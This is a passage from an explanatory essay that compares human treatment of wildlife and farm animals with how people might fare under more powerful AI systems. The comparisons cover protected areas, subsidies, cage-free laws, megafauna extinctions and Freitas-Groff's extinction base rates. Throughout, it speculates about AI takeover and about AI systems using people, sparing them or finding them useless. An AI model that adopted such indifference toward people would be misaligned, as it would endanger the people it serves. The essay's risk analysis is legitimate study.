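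InfoAmazonia's *Fueling ecocide* (2026) counts about 7,000 protected areas under threat from oil and gas projects and cites a UNESCO finding that governments have licensed or offered areas for drilling inside a quarter of the World Heritage sites UNESCO examined. Many of those areas may never produce any oil. Governments can also stop managing a reserve without changing its legal status. In Chile, 22% of the coastal fishing areas that the state had assigned to local communities later lost that arrangement, according to the University of Sydney's *Nature goals at risk due to conservation abandonment* (2025).

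AI systems could revise an agreement about people in the same way when they found a new use for the land. Most people live on low, fairly flat land near water and roads, which is where governments have been least willing to create reserves. AI systems might not want the same places. They don't eat, so fertile soil might be worth nothing to them, while a sunny desert could be valuable for solar power. But they might also need ports, power lines and cooling water, which are mostly near people already. How much they would give up by sparing people would depend on needs that nobody can predict well and that could change after the agreement was made.

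### Paying for the damage

The main causes of wildlife loss are changes in land and sea use, hunting and fishing, climate change, pollution and invasive species, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026). On land, farming does the most damage to habitat. It occupies nearly half of the world's habitable land and, together with forestry, causes most deforestation. Reserves only partly keep farming out. *Global mining has undermined forest conservation within and beyond protected areas* (2026) cites an estimate that nearly 14% of the world's forest loss from 2001 to 2020 was inside protected areas, and that losses there had accelerated.

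Of the $7.3 trillion that went into activities that damaged nature in 2023, UNEP counted about $2.4 trillion as government subsidies for fuel, farming, water, transport and construction. In the same year governments spent just under $200 billion on protecting and restoring nature, about a twelfth as much. Most of them would probably have been glad to get cheap food and fuel without the damage, so the gap isn't evidence that they want wildlife gone more than they want it saved.

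The countries that met in Montreal promised to cut harmful subsidies by at least $500 billion a year by 2030. Casey reports that few have identified which ones they would cut. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's summary, many have set targets for rewarding good practice, but far fewer have committed to reducing harmful subsidies. Carbon Brief's *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030* (2026) lists subsidies among the areas where progress is slowest.

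High cost to the public can't explain this, because cutting a subsidy saves taxpayers money, as cancelling the Tellico Dam would have. The farmers, fishing fleets and fuel users who receive the subsidies would lose money, and they can make trouble for a government that ends the payments. So for a habitat to be protected, the loss has to be small both in total and for anyone who can block the decision. If several AI systems all had to agree to set land aside for people, one system with a valuable use for that land could refuse, even if the others would lose nothing.

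### Extinctions prevented

Although reserves are often in the wrong places, conservation has saved species. In *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021), Friederike Bolam and colleagues asked experts to judge how likely it was that particular species would have died out since 1993 without conservation. They concluded that conservation had prevented 21 to 32 bird and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions. In the same period, 10 bird and 5 mammal species did die out, or probably did. Without conservation, about three to four times as many would have been lost.

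The experts were judging events that never happened, and some of them probably knew the species from working to save them. But several cases are hard to dispute. By 1975 only 13 Puerto Rican parrots were left in the wild, and the species survives today because people bred it in captivity and guarded its nests.

Protected sites helped 19 of the 32 birds, control of invasive species such as rats helped 21, and zoos and captive breeding helped 20. Removing rats from a small island costs far less than buying a fertile valley, so these rescues also fit the idea that weak concern achieves most where there are few obstacles. Such concern can save even a species very close to extinction if its problem is cheap to fix.

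*The positive impact of conservation action* (Penny Langhammer and colleagues, 2024) looks at conservation more broadly, drawing on 186 studies with 665 trials that compared what happened with and without some form of conservation. In about two-thirds of the trials, wildlife did better with conservation, either improving or declining more slowly. In roughly one in five, it did worse. The real success rate may be lower, since projects that can afford careful monitoring are probably better run than others.

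None of this has offset the overall damage. IUCN's Red List, the standard register of extinction risk, covered 172,620 species in its October 2025 update and classed 48,646 of them, about 28%, as threatened with extinction. That percentage doesn't apply to all life, because biologists have assessed nearly every bird and mammal but only a small fraction of insects and fungi. The often-quoted figure of a million threatened species, from a 2019 UN report, is an estimate that includes many species nobody has assessed. The same October 2025 update moved the green turtle from "endangered" to "least concern" after decades of work to protect its nesting beaches and reduce hunting.

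### What the 73% means

The most widely quoted figure about wildlife comes from the Living Planet Index, which the conservation group WWF publishes every two years. The 2026 edition reports that wildlife populations declined by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022. *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) explains that many headlines have wrongly taken this to mean the world has lost 73% of its wild animals.

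The index covers 35,803 populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. A population here means the animals of one species in one place, such as the herons on a particular lake. Researchers work out how fast each population has grown or shrunk, then take a geometric mean, which averages proportional changes regardless of population size. They give some populations more weight than others.

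Suppose the index covers only two bird populations, weighted equally. One grows from 10,000 birds to 10,500, or 1.05 times its original size. The other falls from 100 birds to 7, or 0.07 times its original size. The geometric mean is √(1.05 × 0.07) ≈ 0.27, so the index falls by 73%, even though the total number of birds rises from 10,100 to 10,507.

In the data, 50% of the populations were declining, 43% were growing and 7% were stable. The average is so low because some populations collapsed, and a collapse lowers a geometric mean much more than ordinary growth raises it. The reported average decline rose from 69% in the 2022 edition to 73% in 2024 and 2026, mainly because researchers had added populations and stopped counting species outside their native range.

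The index is still useful as a warning that many populations are in serious trouble. It can't be a starting estimate for how many people would die under more powerful AI systems, because it doesn't measure what share of animals died, or even how many animals there are now compared with 1970.

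## Farm animals: weak concern against a profitable use

People harm most wild animals as a side effect of taking the land or water the animals live in. They breed farm animals on purpose to sell them, and making those animals more comfortable would usually raise their price. Farm animals are therefore the best evidence of what weak concern achieves when the stronger party profits from using the weaker one. This evidence would apply to people under powerful AI systems only if those systems had a profitable use for people, which is far from certain.

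### Eighty billion land animals a year

People slaughtered more than 73 billion chickens in 2021, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) listed by the food news site Green Queen. Adding ducks (4.3 billion), pigs (1.4 billion), turkeys, sheep, goats and cattle brings the total to about 81 billion land animals, or ten for every person alive.

The industry reports fish by the tonne rather than counting them, so researchers estimate the number by dividing the tonnage by the typical weight of each species. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* gives one estimate of 77 billion farmed fish killed a year and another nearly twice as high. Neither includes wild-caught fish, which Alison Mood and Phil Brooke, who specialize in these calculations, estimate at between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion a year from 2000 to 2019.

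People slaughtered about 6.6 billion chickens in 1961, when the FAO's records begin. That number has since grown elevenfold, while meat production by weight has grown fivefold and the human population about 2.6-fold. The number of animals killed has grown faster than the weight of meat because people now eat much more chicken, and it takes well over a hundred chickens to supply as much meat as one cow. Someone who swaps beef for chicken to help the climate therefore increases the number of animals killed.

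### Who counts as factory-farmed

The Sentience Institute estimates that 74% of the world's farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish live in factory farms. About 31 billion land animals are alive on farms at any time, so roughly 23 billion of them are in factory farms.

The estimate is much firmer for the United States than for the world. The Sentience Institute used the US government's farm census to count land animals on farms that met the federal definition of a concentrated animal feeding operation (CAFO). It found that 99% of American farm animals live on such farms, ranging from 74.9% of cows, many of which graze, to more than 99.9% of chickens raised for meat. No such census exists for the world, so the global figure relies heavily on older numbers from the Worldwatch Institute, whose method the Sentience Institute calls unclear. Our World in Data considers a global figure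 of three-quarters reasonable because other countries farm less intensively than the United States, which is a sensible judgement but not a separate count.

The federal definition depends mainly on how many animals a farm confines and how it handles their manure. A barn with 100,000 hens meets it whether the hens are caged or loose on the floor. If every American egg farm stopped using cages, the share of hens in factory farms would hardly change, so the percentage is a poor measure of whether reforms have worked.

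### How price competition filled the cages

More than four in five Americans tell pollsters that they oppose close confinement. It spread anyway, because farmers who used it could sell for less.

Suppose eggs sell for $1.00 a dozen and cost every farmer 95 cents to produce. One farmer moves her hens into cages, which saves labour and feed and cuts her costs to 75 cents. She now earns 25 cents a dozen instead of 5, so she expands and her neighbours copy her. The extra eggs push the price down to 80 cents. A farmer who still keeps his hens loose now loses 15 cents a dozen and has to buy cages or close. The farmers who remain earn 5 cents a dozen, as they did at the start, and shoppers pay 20 cents less. The agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described this process in 1958 and called it a treadmill.

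Kind farmers don't prevent this outcome, because those who refuse to use cages go out of business and leave the industry to those who will. Shoppers could stop it by paying more for cage-free eggs, but eggs from caged hens look and taste much like any others.

Competition also changed the animals. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens of a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older breed weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. The newer birds produce much cheaper meat, but their fast growth contributes to lameness and heart failure. Banning cages doesn't address these health problems, and farmers don't usually keep meat chickens in cages.

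A country that bans a cheap farming method can lose farms to foreign competitors that still use it. Britain banned narrow stalls for pregnant pigs from 1999 but still let shops sell imported pork from farms that used them. Over the next several years, its breeding herd shrank by roughly 40%. A strong pound and outbreaks of disease were partly responsible, but British farmers blamed the ban. Later campaigners tried to write rules that also covered imports.

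### Bigger cages, then none

In 1999 the European Union's governments agreed to ban bare "battery" cages, which gave each hen 550 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper. The ban took effect in 2012, and 13 countries missed the deadline. Farmers could still use "enriched" cages, with a nest, a perch and 750 square centimetres per hen. The European Commission, the EU's executive, expected the change to add less than one euro cent to the cost of an egg. A little under 40% of the EU's hens still live in enriched cages.

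In 2008, Californians passed Proposition 2, which required that hens, pregnant pigs and calves raised for veal have room to turn around and stretch their limbs. Many voters thought they had banned cages, but the result was larger ones. The measure did not mention cages, so egg producers argued that larger cages would comply, and the state's food safety rules allowed 116 square inches per hen, almost exactly the European standard of 750 square centimetres.

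Later measures were stricter. Question 3 in Massachusetts (2016) and Proposition 12 in California (2018) set minimum standards for hens, breeding pigs and veal calves, and also banned the sale of eggs, veal and many cuts of pork from farms that fell short, wherever those farms were. Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded* reports that more than 7.5 million Californians voted for Proposition 12.

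| Reform | Public vote in favour | Took effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on bare cages (1999) | none held | 2012 | 12 years |
| California Proposition 2 (2008) | 63% | 2015 | 6 years |
| Massachusetts Question 3 (2016) | 78% | eggs 2022, pork 2023 | 5 to 7 years |
| California Proposition 12 (2018) | 63% | eggs 2022, pork fully in 2024 | 3 to 5 years |

A laying hen usually lives less than two years, so none of the hens alive when these reforms passed benefited from them.

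Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, but the state raises hardly any pigs, so Proposition 12 mostly affected farms in states such as Iowa, whose residents had no vote on it. The pork industry sued, arguing that one state could not regulate farming in others. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the challenge 5–4. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law treated Californian and outside producers alike, and he doubted that judges could weigh the welfare of pigs against the price of pork. The four dissenters would have let the industry try to prove that the burden on other states was too great.

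The ruling lets a large buyer set terms for producers it has no other power over. An AI system that cared about people might similarly refuse to trade with any system that mistreated them. This would work only if the other systems gained more from its trade than from the mistreatment.

### Two cents an egg

William Matthews and Daniel Sumner (2015) compared costs on a commercial American farm that kept hens in three kinds of housing. Eggs from cage-free barns cost 36% more to produce than eggs from ordinary cages, a difference of about two cents an egg at the time. Shops often charge a much larger premium.

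An American eats about 280 eggs a year, so at two cents an egg, a cage-free rule costs each person about $5.60 a year. That is around 70 millionths of average income, while people give two or three millionths of world output to charities for farmed animals. If Californians understood the price and meant their votes, they agreed to give up far more under a general rule than people give when asked for donations. But many people who vote for cage-free eggs don't buy them, so 70 millionths may overstate what they would give up.

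Actual prices rose more than expected from the farm costs, at least at first. Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk (2018) found that California's 2015 rules initially raised egg prices there by about a third, and that the increase had shrunk to about 9% after a year and a half. They also estimated that the state had 35% fewer hens than it would have had without the rules. Pork was more expensive to reform. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture found that prices for the cuts covered by Proposition 12 rose about 20% in California once enforcement began.

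### What companies promised

Campaigners have also gone directly to the companies that buy eggs. In 2015 McDonald's promised to stop using eggs from caged hens in its American restaurants within ten years, and it met that goal early. Hundreds of other companies made similar promises, often after campaigners threatened them with bad publicity.

The Open Wing Alliance, the coalition of campaign groups behind many of these pledges, reports that companies have kept about nine in ten of those that have come due. That figure gives a small hotel chain the same weight as a large supermarket chain, regardless of how many eggs each buys. Several of the largest American grocers, which had promised to finish by 2025, did much worse. Walmart warned that it would miss its target, and Kroger replaced a promise of 100% with a goal of about 70% by 2030.

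Restaurants probably found it easier than supermarkets to switch to cage-free eggs because their customers never see the price of the egg. The price of breakfast includes the extra few cents, and customers can't choose caged eggs instead. Supermarkets sell both kinds side by side, and many shoppers pick the cheaper one.

Even so, the share of American hens living outside cages rose from under a fifth in 2016 to more than two-fifths in 2025, through company pledges and state laws. Companies have also promised to buy slower-growing breeds of meat chicken, which would cost them more, but they have made much less progress on this.

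### The votes that campaigners lost

In September 2022, 62.86% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming, according to the provisional count in The Poultry Site's *Swiss reject initiative to ban factory farming* (2022). The measure would have raised the legal minimum for all farm animals to the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, the main organic label. According to the Swiss government's *Factory Farming Initiative*, imported food would have had to meet the same standards, which would have breached trade agreements. The government also warned of higher costs and food prices.

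Food Ingredients First's *Swiss reject ban on factory farming to avert price crisis* (2022) reports that one opponent of the ban predicted animal products would cost 20% to 40% more. A household that earns 120,000 francs a year and spends 2,500 of them on meat, milk and eggs would then pay an extra 500 to 1,000 francs, or about 0.4% to 0.8% of its income. Opponents have reason to exaggerate, but the true cost would probably still have been many times what Californians accepted for eggs.

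Swiss voters have supported other animal protections. In 1978 about 82% of them approved the law under which the government later ended battery cages, twenty years before the EU did. These protections may have hurt the 2022 campaign, in which the main dispute was whether the existing rules were already strict enough. In an account of the defeat, Naoki Peter, co-president of the group behind the measure, says the other side had far more money and the campaign found credible allies among farmers too late. The measure failed even though it allowed up to 25 years for the change.

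Two American measures lost in November 2024. One would have closed Denver's only working slaughterhouse, and about 65% of the votes counted by the next evening were against it, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). The employee-owned plant processed about 1,500 lambs a day and provided 160 jobs. Denver is more liberal than the country, but support there was well below the 49% who favored banning slaughterhouses in the national poll, where nobody's job was at stake.

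Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, voted on Measure J, which would have given large animal farms three years to close or shrink and offered their workers retraining, according to Ballotpedia's *Sonoma County, California, Measure J, Concentrated Animal Feeding Operations Initiative (November 2024)*. The Sonoma State Star, a student newspaper, reported that 85% of the votes counted so far were against the measure and that it would affect 21 farms. Opponents had warned that it would ruin family farms and do $500 million in damage to the local economy, according to KQED's *Sonoma County Measures*.

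On the same day, Berkeley banned the same kind of farm, with 61% in favour. Both measures used the federal definition (Dusseault, 2024, *Sonoma County measure to ban animal farms*), but Berkeley had no such farms (Western Livestock Journal, 2024, *Berkeley passes first-ever CAFO ban*). The last site that met the definition, a racetrack with 1,400 horses, had closed that summer. KALW (2024) found no organized opposition to the ban.

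### Cost, jobs and closing things down

| Vote | In favour | Cost to voters | Local business at risk | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts 2016 | 78% | A few cents an egg, more for pork | Almost none | Change how farms keep animals |
| California 2008 | 63% | A few cents an egg | A large egg industry | Change how farms keep animals |
| California 2018 | 63% | A few cents an egg, more for pork | Egg farms, few pig farms | Change how farms keep animals |
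| Berkeley 2024 | 61% | None | None | Ban farms that did not exist |
| Switzerland 2022 | 37% | Perhaps 20–40% on animal products | Farms below the organic standard | Change how farms keep animals |
| Denver 2024 | 35% | Small | 160 jobs | Close a slaughterhouse |
| Sonoma 2024 | 15% | Uncertain | 21 farms | Close or shrink large farms |

No single explanation fits every row. High food prices can explain the Swiss result but not Denver's, since most households there rarely buy lamb. Local jobs can explain the Denver and Sonoma results, but Proposition 2 won easily in California in 2008 even though the state had about 20 million laying hens. Voters seem more willing to change a practice than to end one, except in Switzerland, where the change was expensive.

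The winning measures all cost each voter little and closed no identifiable business. Seven votes are too few to show which mattered more. The comparison of Sonoma and Berkeley comes closest to isolating the effect of local farms, but Berkeley is one of the most left-wing cities in the country, and more than 15% of its voters would probably have supported Measure J even if the city had farms.

In Denver, 58% of voters also rejected a ban on selling fur. Few of them buy fur and few jobs depended on it, so cost doesn't explain the result well. Some people may dislike telling others what to buy, which would fit the finding that 97% of Americans called eating animals a personal choice.

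### The cage laws in December 2026

The pork industry took its case to Congress after losing in court. The Save Our Bacon Act would stop states from applying rules like Proposition 12 to meat from elsewhere. The House put it into the farm bill, the large package that sets agricultural policy, but the Senate's version left it out, according to Moynihan's *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’* (2026). The text that negotiators released on December 6 also omits it, according to SEJ's *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026). Cameron's *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* reports that Congress then had until December 11 to pass the package.

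Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) counts this as the fifth failed attempt since 2008 to override the state laws. The group campaigned against the act and lists more than 5,300 farmers and producers among its allies. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who opposed the act, told Moynihan that he gets about 5% more for hogs he sells in California. Farmers who paid to convert their barns now have a market to defend against cheaper competitors. Based on Mancur Olson's argument about small groups with a lot to lose, we would usually expect defeat for farm animals, but here some of those groups had a stake in keeping the rule.

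The European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023, after nearly 1.4 million people signed a petition. It missed the deadline, and the petitioners sued. On November 25, 2026, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not setting a new timetable, as Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) reports. The judges did not order a ban. By then the Commission had announced new rules for hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by July 2027, but none for ducks and rabbits.

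A leaked draft would give EU egg producers 12 years to stop using cages, so some cages could remain until 2040, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). That would be 41 years after the EU decided to ban bare cages. Humane World for Animals' *12 years is too long* calls the draft a major step forward but far too slow.

Oregon's Initiative Petition 28, the most ambitious new ballot measure, would have banned hunting, fishing, livestock farming and animal research (Shumway, 2026, *Oregon’s IP 28 won’t be on November ballots*). It never reached voters because officials found in July that it had too few valid signatures (VanderHart, 2026, *Proposal to ban hunting, fishing in Oregon doesn’t make November ballot*).

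### Slow progress or small concessions

This record can also be read as slow progress, with each reform making the next one easier. Europe went from bare cages to larger ones and now plans to have none. Californians voted for more space in 2008 and for cage-free eggs in 2018, and Congress has repeatedly declined to undo the result. Attitudes may also be shifting between generations. According to Peter, 43% of Swiss voters under 30 supported the ban on factory farming, compared with 27% of those aged 70 and over. Younger voters may become more conservative as they age, but if they don't, a similar measure could pass in a few decades.

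A less hopeful reading is that people accept protections for farm animals that cost a cent or two, but keep eating more of the animals. Since 1961, the number of chickens slaughtered annually has risen by an average of 1.1 billion a year, about thirty times the number of hens needed to supply California with eggs. The cage laws also cover few kinds of animal. By the Sentience Institute's estimates, fish make up about 78% of farmed animals and meat chickens another 12%. Laying hens, pigs and cows together make up about 7%, so Proposition 12 would not affect the other 93% even if every country adopted it.

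Both accounts are accurate, because one describes how people treat certain animals and the other describes how many animals they use, but they lead to different predictions for the next few decades. If concern for animals is gradually outweighing profit, reforms should spread to meat chickens and fish, where they would cost much more. If people are only making cheap concessions, reform should stall once hens are out of their cages. The EU's promised rules for meat chickens will be an early test.

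For now the evidence supports the less hopeful reading, since voters and companies have rarely accepted large costs to help farm animals. Weak concern has improved conditions for these animals several times, but it has not yet stopped animal farming from growing worldwide. If AI systems profited from using people, a similar pattern would mean that they treated some people better, years after agreeing to do so, with no limit on how many people they used.

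## Choosing the comparison class and checking where it breaks down

Chickens, whales and the snail darter have fared very differently under human power. Anyone who uses such cases to forecast how people would fare under more powerful AI systems has to decide which species people would resemble. That choice can move the estimated risk of human extinction from under 1% to more than 50%.

Forecasters call the set of past cases they choose a *comparison class*, or reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it the *base rate*. For example, an insurer prices a young man's car insurance from the crashes of other young men. The insurer has records of millions of drivers, and its customer clearly belongs among them, but AI systems with power over people have no such obvious comparison class.

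### Freitas-Groff's estimates

In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected base rates from newly capable species, governments and companies, earlier inventions, the AI systems of the time, faulty consumer products, and known extinction threats such as asteroids. For each class he estimated how often something comparable to human extinction had happened, how large a share of resources the newcomer had taken, or both. He then averaged the results, giving the most weight to species. This gave a chance of between about 0.03% and 4% that AI would cause human extinction by 2070, depending on the method of averaging. The average share of humanity's resources that AI would control was 16% to 26%. He called the exercise rough and meant the numbers as a starting point.

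For species, he asked what share of other species dies out because a newly capable one appears. His fifty-year estimates ran from 0 to 67%, with an arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a geometric mean of 0.524%. (A more detailed section of the same document has 8.24% and 0.907%, probably from a different version of his weights.)

The range is so wide because he counted the human record in several ways. As far as he knew, no other ape or monkey had caused extinctions. He therefore divided the human figures by eight to get an average for great ape species, including humans, and by 450 to get an average for all primates.

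| Losses after humans appeared | Humans | Average great ape species | Average primate species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species of large animals | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34.1% | 4.26% | 0.076% |
| All mammals, projected over 100 years | 15.9% | 1.99% | 0.035% |

Of the large-animal genera (groups of closely related species), 67% died out. Plant-eating mammals that people released on islands did not raise bird species' chance of extinction, but each new predator on an island raised it by about 0.6 percentage points.

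Humans took tens of thousands of years to do all this, so Freitas-Groff had to decide how much of it AI systems could match in fifty years. He gave weight to two assumptions. One was that AI systems would act at the pace of a biological species, in which case they would cause almost no extinctions in that time. The other was that their effects would depend on how much computation they did, in which case fifty years would be enough to match everything humans have done so far.

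His computing estimates came from an earlier report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and he projected AI's share of the economy partly from a 2017 McKinsey study of automation. To estimate the chance of an AI system killing everyone, he extrapolated from a database of AI accidents, but he warned that none of the statistical curves he tried fitted the data. These AI forecasts date from spring 2023 and are too old to use as current estimates, though his figures for extinct animals are much less outdated.

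### Why the two means differ

The top row of the table shows why his arithmetic mean is about thirteen times his geometric mean. The ordinary average of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is 18.8%. To get the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff's method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the root and converts back:

(1 × 0.0667 × 0.00111)^(1/3) ≈ 0.042, which is a probability of about 4.0%.

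Suppose there were 4,500 primate species instead of 450, so that the last figure was 0.011%. The arithmetic mean would barely change, at 18.75%, but the geometric mean would fall by more than half, to 1.9%. This is because an arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest estimate, while very small estimates greatly lower a geometric mean. Freitas-Groff's list has one or two very small estimates for every large one.

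If exactly one of the three classes is correct, and each is equally likely to be, the chance of extinction is the arithmetic mean of their figures. A geometric mean is better suited to combining several people's guesses about the same quantity. Choosing a comparison class seems closer to the first situation, so 6.69% is probably the better summary of his list.

It is still a poor answer to what would happen after an AI takeover. The average primate has a low score because baboons and gibbons never gained power over other species. If we assume that AI systems have taken over, only the human figures are relevant. The arithmetic mean of 67%, 50%, 34.1% and 15.9% is 42%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 40%, so the choice of average hardly matters any more. Neither number is a good forecast, because three of the four figures measure largely the same extinctions.

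### Large animals after people arrived

*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that 46 of the 57 known species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more had died out by the year 1000. They included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a marsupial the size of a rhinoceros. Hardly any mammal species under 10 kilograms disappeared from the continents in the same period.

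Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that 23% mainly blamed humans, 23% mainly blamed the climate and 20% blamed both. Most of the others named no main cause. The geography, though, points towards humans. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* found that the history of human settlement explained 64% of the variation between regions, while the best model using only climate explained 20%. Losses never exceeded 13% in sub-Saharan Africa, where large animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for a very long time. They were extremely high in Australia and the Americas, where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive. Someone who still thinks the climate caused half of the losses should halve the 50% figure before applying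 it to AI.

Even if humans caused these extinctions, they may not have known it. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that the continent's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. A population of 10,000 animals that shrinks by 0.1% a year loses ten animals in the first year and takes about 9,200 years to fall to one. No hunter could have noticed such a slow decline, and people never collectively decided whether to spare the animals.

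These prehistoric extinctions therefore show what happened when people hunted large animals without deciding collectively what to do about them. They provide little evidence of how well a group's slight concern for others would protect them if the group knew the consequences of its choices, as AI systems presumably would. The comparison is too gloomy in that respect, although AI systems could also do the damage much faster.

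The contrast between Africa and the Americas may matter too. Freitas-Groff gives losses of 62–80% for the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, and 11–26% for Africa and Eurasia. A common explanation is that African animals evolved to be wary of people as people gradually became better hunters. People have had only a few years to get used to capable AI systems, which is too short for a similar wariness to evolve. But unlike ground sloths, people can learn within a lifetime and pass on warnings.

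An adult human is also a large animal by the usual definition, which is 45 kilograms or more. Large animals are vulnerable because they breed slowly, and people breed slowly too. But no mammoth species had a population of eight billion, so the human population would have to fall much further before people died out.

*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructed the population histories of 139 surviving species of large animals from their DNA and found declines in 91% of them. It estimates that the total number and weight of large wild animals fell by 92–95% over 50,000 years. The same proportional loss today would leave between 400 million and 640 million people. This is not a prediction, but a forecast that counted only extinctions would miss losses on that scale.

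### Mammals, great apes and rats

Mammals as a whole have done much better. Of about 6,000 species, IUCN lists 96 as having died out since 1500, or less than 2%. In its 2026 figures, it lists another 1,372 as threatened, about 26% of the species with enough data to judge.

Even within this class, the forecast depends on how the forecaster uses the data. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* reports that 351 mammal species have died out since the start of the Late Pleistocene, about 129,000 years ago, and that losses at today's rate would match that total in about 810 years. At that rate, roughly 43 species would die out per century, or 0.7% of mammal species. Freitas-Groff's projection of 15.9% for the same class would mean losing about 950 in a century. His projection is higher because it is based on how many species are now in danger and assumes that a large share of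 them will die out within a century. Conservation could save many of them, or their decline could speed up.

Many mammals have died out without anyone wanting them gone. Artensterben's *2026* (2026), an article on a German website about extinct species, reports that the IUCN listed six Australian marsupials as extinct in July 2026, all of them missing for decades. Australia has lost more than 40 mammal species since Europeans settled there, and cats and foxes that the settlers brought were among the main causes. People could face a similar danger from machines that AI systems built for some other purpose and did not watch closely.

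The numbat, the marsupial that Australians offered the most money to protect, recovered from about 300 animals in the late 1970s to between 2,000 and 3,000. Conservationists controlled cats and foxes, bred numbats at Perth Zoo and released them. The species still occupies only about 0.04% of its original range.

The other great apes are our closest living relatives, and people like them more than almost any other wild animals. The IUCN classes all seven species as endangered or critically endangered. Samantha Strindberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that there were about 360,000 western lowland gorillas, by far the most numerous kind, and that the population was shrinking by 2.7% a year. At that rate it would halve in about 25 years.

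People's affection for apes hasn't protected them better partly because those who feel it rarely have to give anything up. Most of them live far from any wild gorilla, while the farmers and hunters who would have to leave the forest alone are often poor. An AI system that cared about people would be in the same position as someone who loves gorillas from far away if most people lived on territory that other systems controlled.

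Mountain gorillas are an exception. Their numbers have grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, with guards and vets looking after some of them almost individually. But a tourist in Rwanda pays $1,500 to spend an hour with them, so we can't tell how many there would be if nobody paid to see them.

Farmed species have had the opposite experience. There are well over a billion cattle, but the last known aurochs, the wild ancestor of European cattle, died in Poland in 1627. Svenning and colleagues note that the Indian aurochs also survives only as domestic cattle.

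Some animals thrive near people without being useful to them. American government hunters kill tens of thousands of coyotes a year, yet coyotes have spread across most of the continent. City rats survive mainly because killing the last few would cost too much. On the remote island of South Georgia, conservationists removed every rat by dropping poison from helicopters over all the land the rats could reach. People breed far more slowly than rats and are much easier to find, so they probably could not survive the way coyotes and city rats do.

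| Comparison class | Useful, in the way or neither | Cost of sparing it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mammals after human arrival | Useful as food | High for hunters who relied on them | 46 of the 57 largest plant-eaters extinct |
| All mammals | Mostly neither, until someone wants the land | Usually low | Under 2% extinct since 1500, about 26% threatened |
| Great apes | In the way of farms, mines and logging, and sometimes useful as food | Moderate, and mostly falls on poor people nearby | All seven species survive, and all are endangered |
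| Farmed species | Useful | Giving up the meat, milk or eggs | Very numerous, mostly with short lives on factory farms |
| Species that thrive near people | A nuisance or neither | Low, and often cheaper than removal | Stable or growing, despite culls |

How much people like an animal explains little about how well its species fares. Gorillas are far more popular than rats and are doing far worse. How useful the animal is, how much people would give up to spare it, and how fast it breeds explain more.

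People might also move from one row to another. At first they would often be in the way, as gorillas are. Once AI systems could use the rest of the solar system, they might have as little reason to disturb people as people now have to disturb most small mammals, but this would help only the people who had survived the earlier, more dangerous period.

### If people were useless

Farmers look after bees partly because bees pollinate their crops. AI systems that could do every job better and more cheaply than people would have no such reason to look after people. This makes the outlook for people worse than it is for useful wild animals.

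Humans have protected some animals because they were useful, but they have also killed a great many for the same reason. Hunters killed mammoths for food, and companies fill sheds with chickens to sell the meat. If AI systems had no use for people, they would have no reason to farm them, but they would also lack the best reason to protect them. Whether they spared people would then depend on how much they had to give up to do so.

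At first, AI systems would probably need people to run power stations and chip factories. That would protect some people during the years when sparing them required the systems to give up the most, but it would do little for anyone whose work the systems didn't need.

### If AI systems were richer

A civilization with the Sun's entire energy output would need only a tiny share of it to spare people. That abundance should help people, provided that the civilization's concern for them doesn't shrink as fast as the share needed to spare them.

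People in richer countries say they would pay more to protect wildlife, but the amount rises more slowly than their income. In *Are There Income Effects on Global Willingness to Pay for Biodiversity Conservation?* (2009), Jette Bredahl Jacobsen and Nick Hanley combined 145 survey estimates from around the world and found that when income rises by 1%, the amount people say they would pay rises by about 0.4%. At that rate, if a household earning $50,000 would pay $50 a year for a forest, one earning $500,000 would pay about $125, and the share of income offered would fall from 0.1% to 0.025%. The richer household would still save a forest that cost $100 a year, while the poorer one would not.

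Large animals have also returned to some rich regions. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s wolf numbers in Europe have risen by more than 1,800%, and red deer and wild boar numbers by more than 300% each. They attribute this to greater tolerance. Other changes probably helped, since European farmers abandoned a lot of poor land during the same decades and Europeans now import food from places where farmers are still clearing forest. Richer people also eat more meat, so income raises both concern for animals and the number people kill.

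On balance, greater wealth in AI systems seems to favour people's survival, but much of wealth's effect on how humans treat other species comes from humans having most of what they need. A family that no longer depends on its sheep can tolerate wolves. An AI system that always had an equally good use for one more solar panel might never have enough to become more tolerant in this way.

### If AI systems coordinated better

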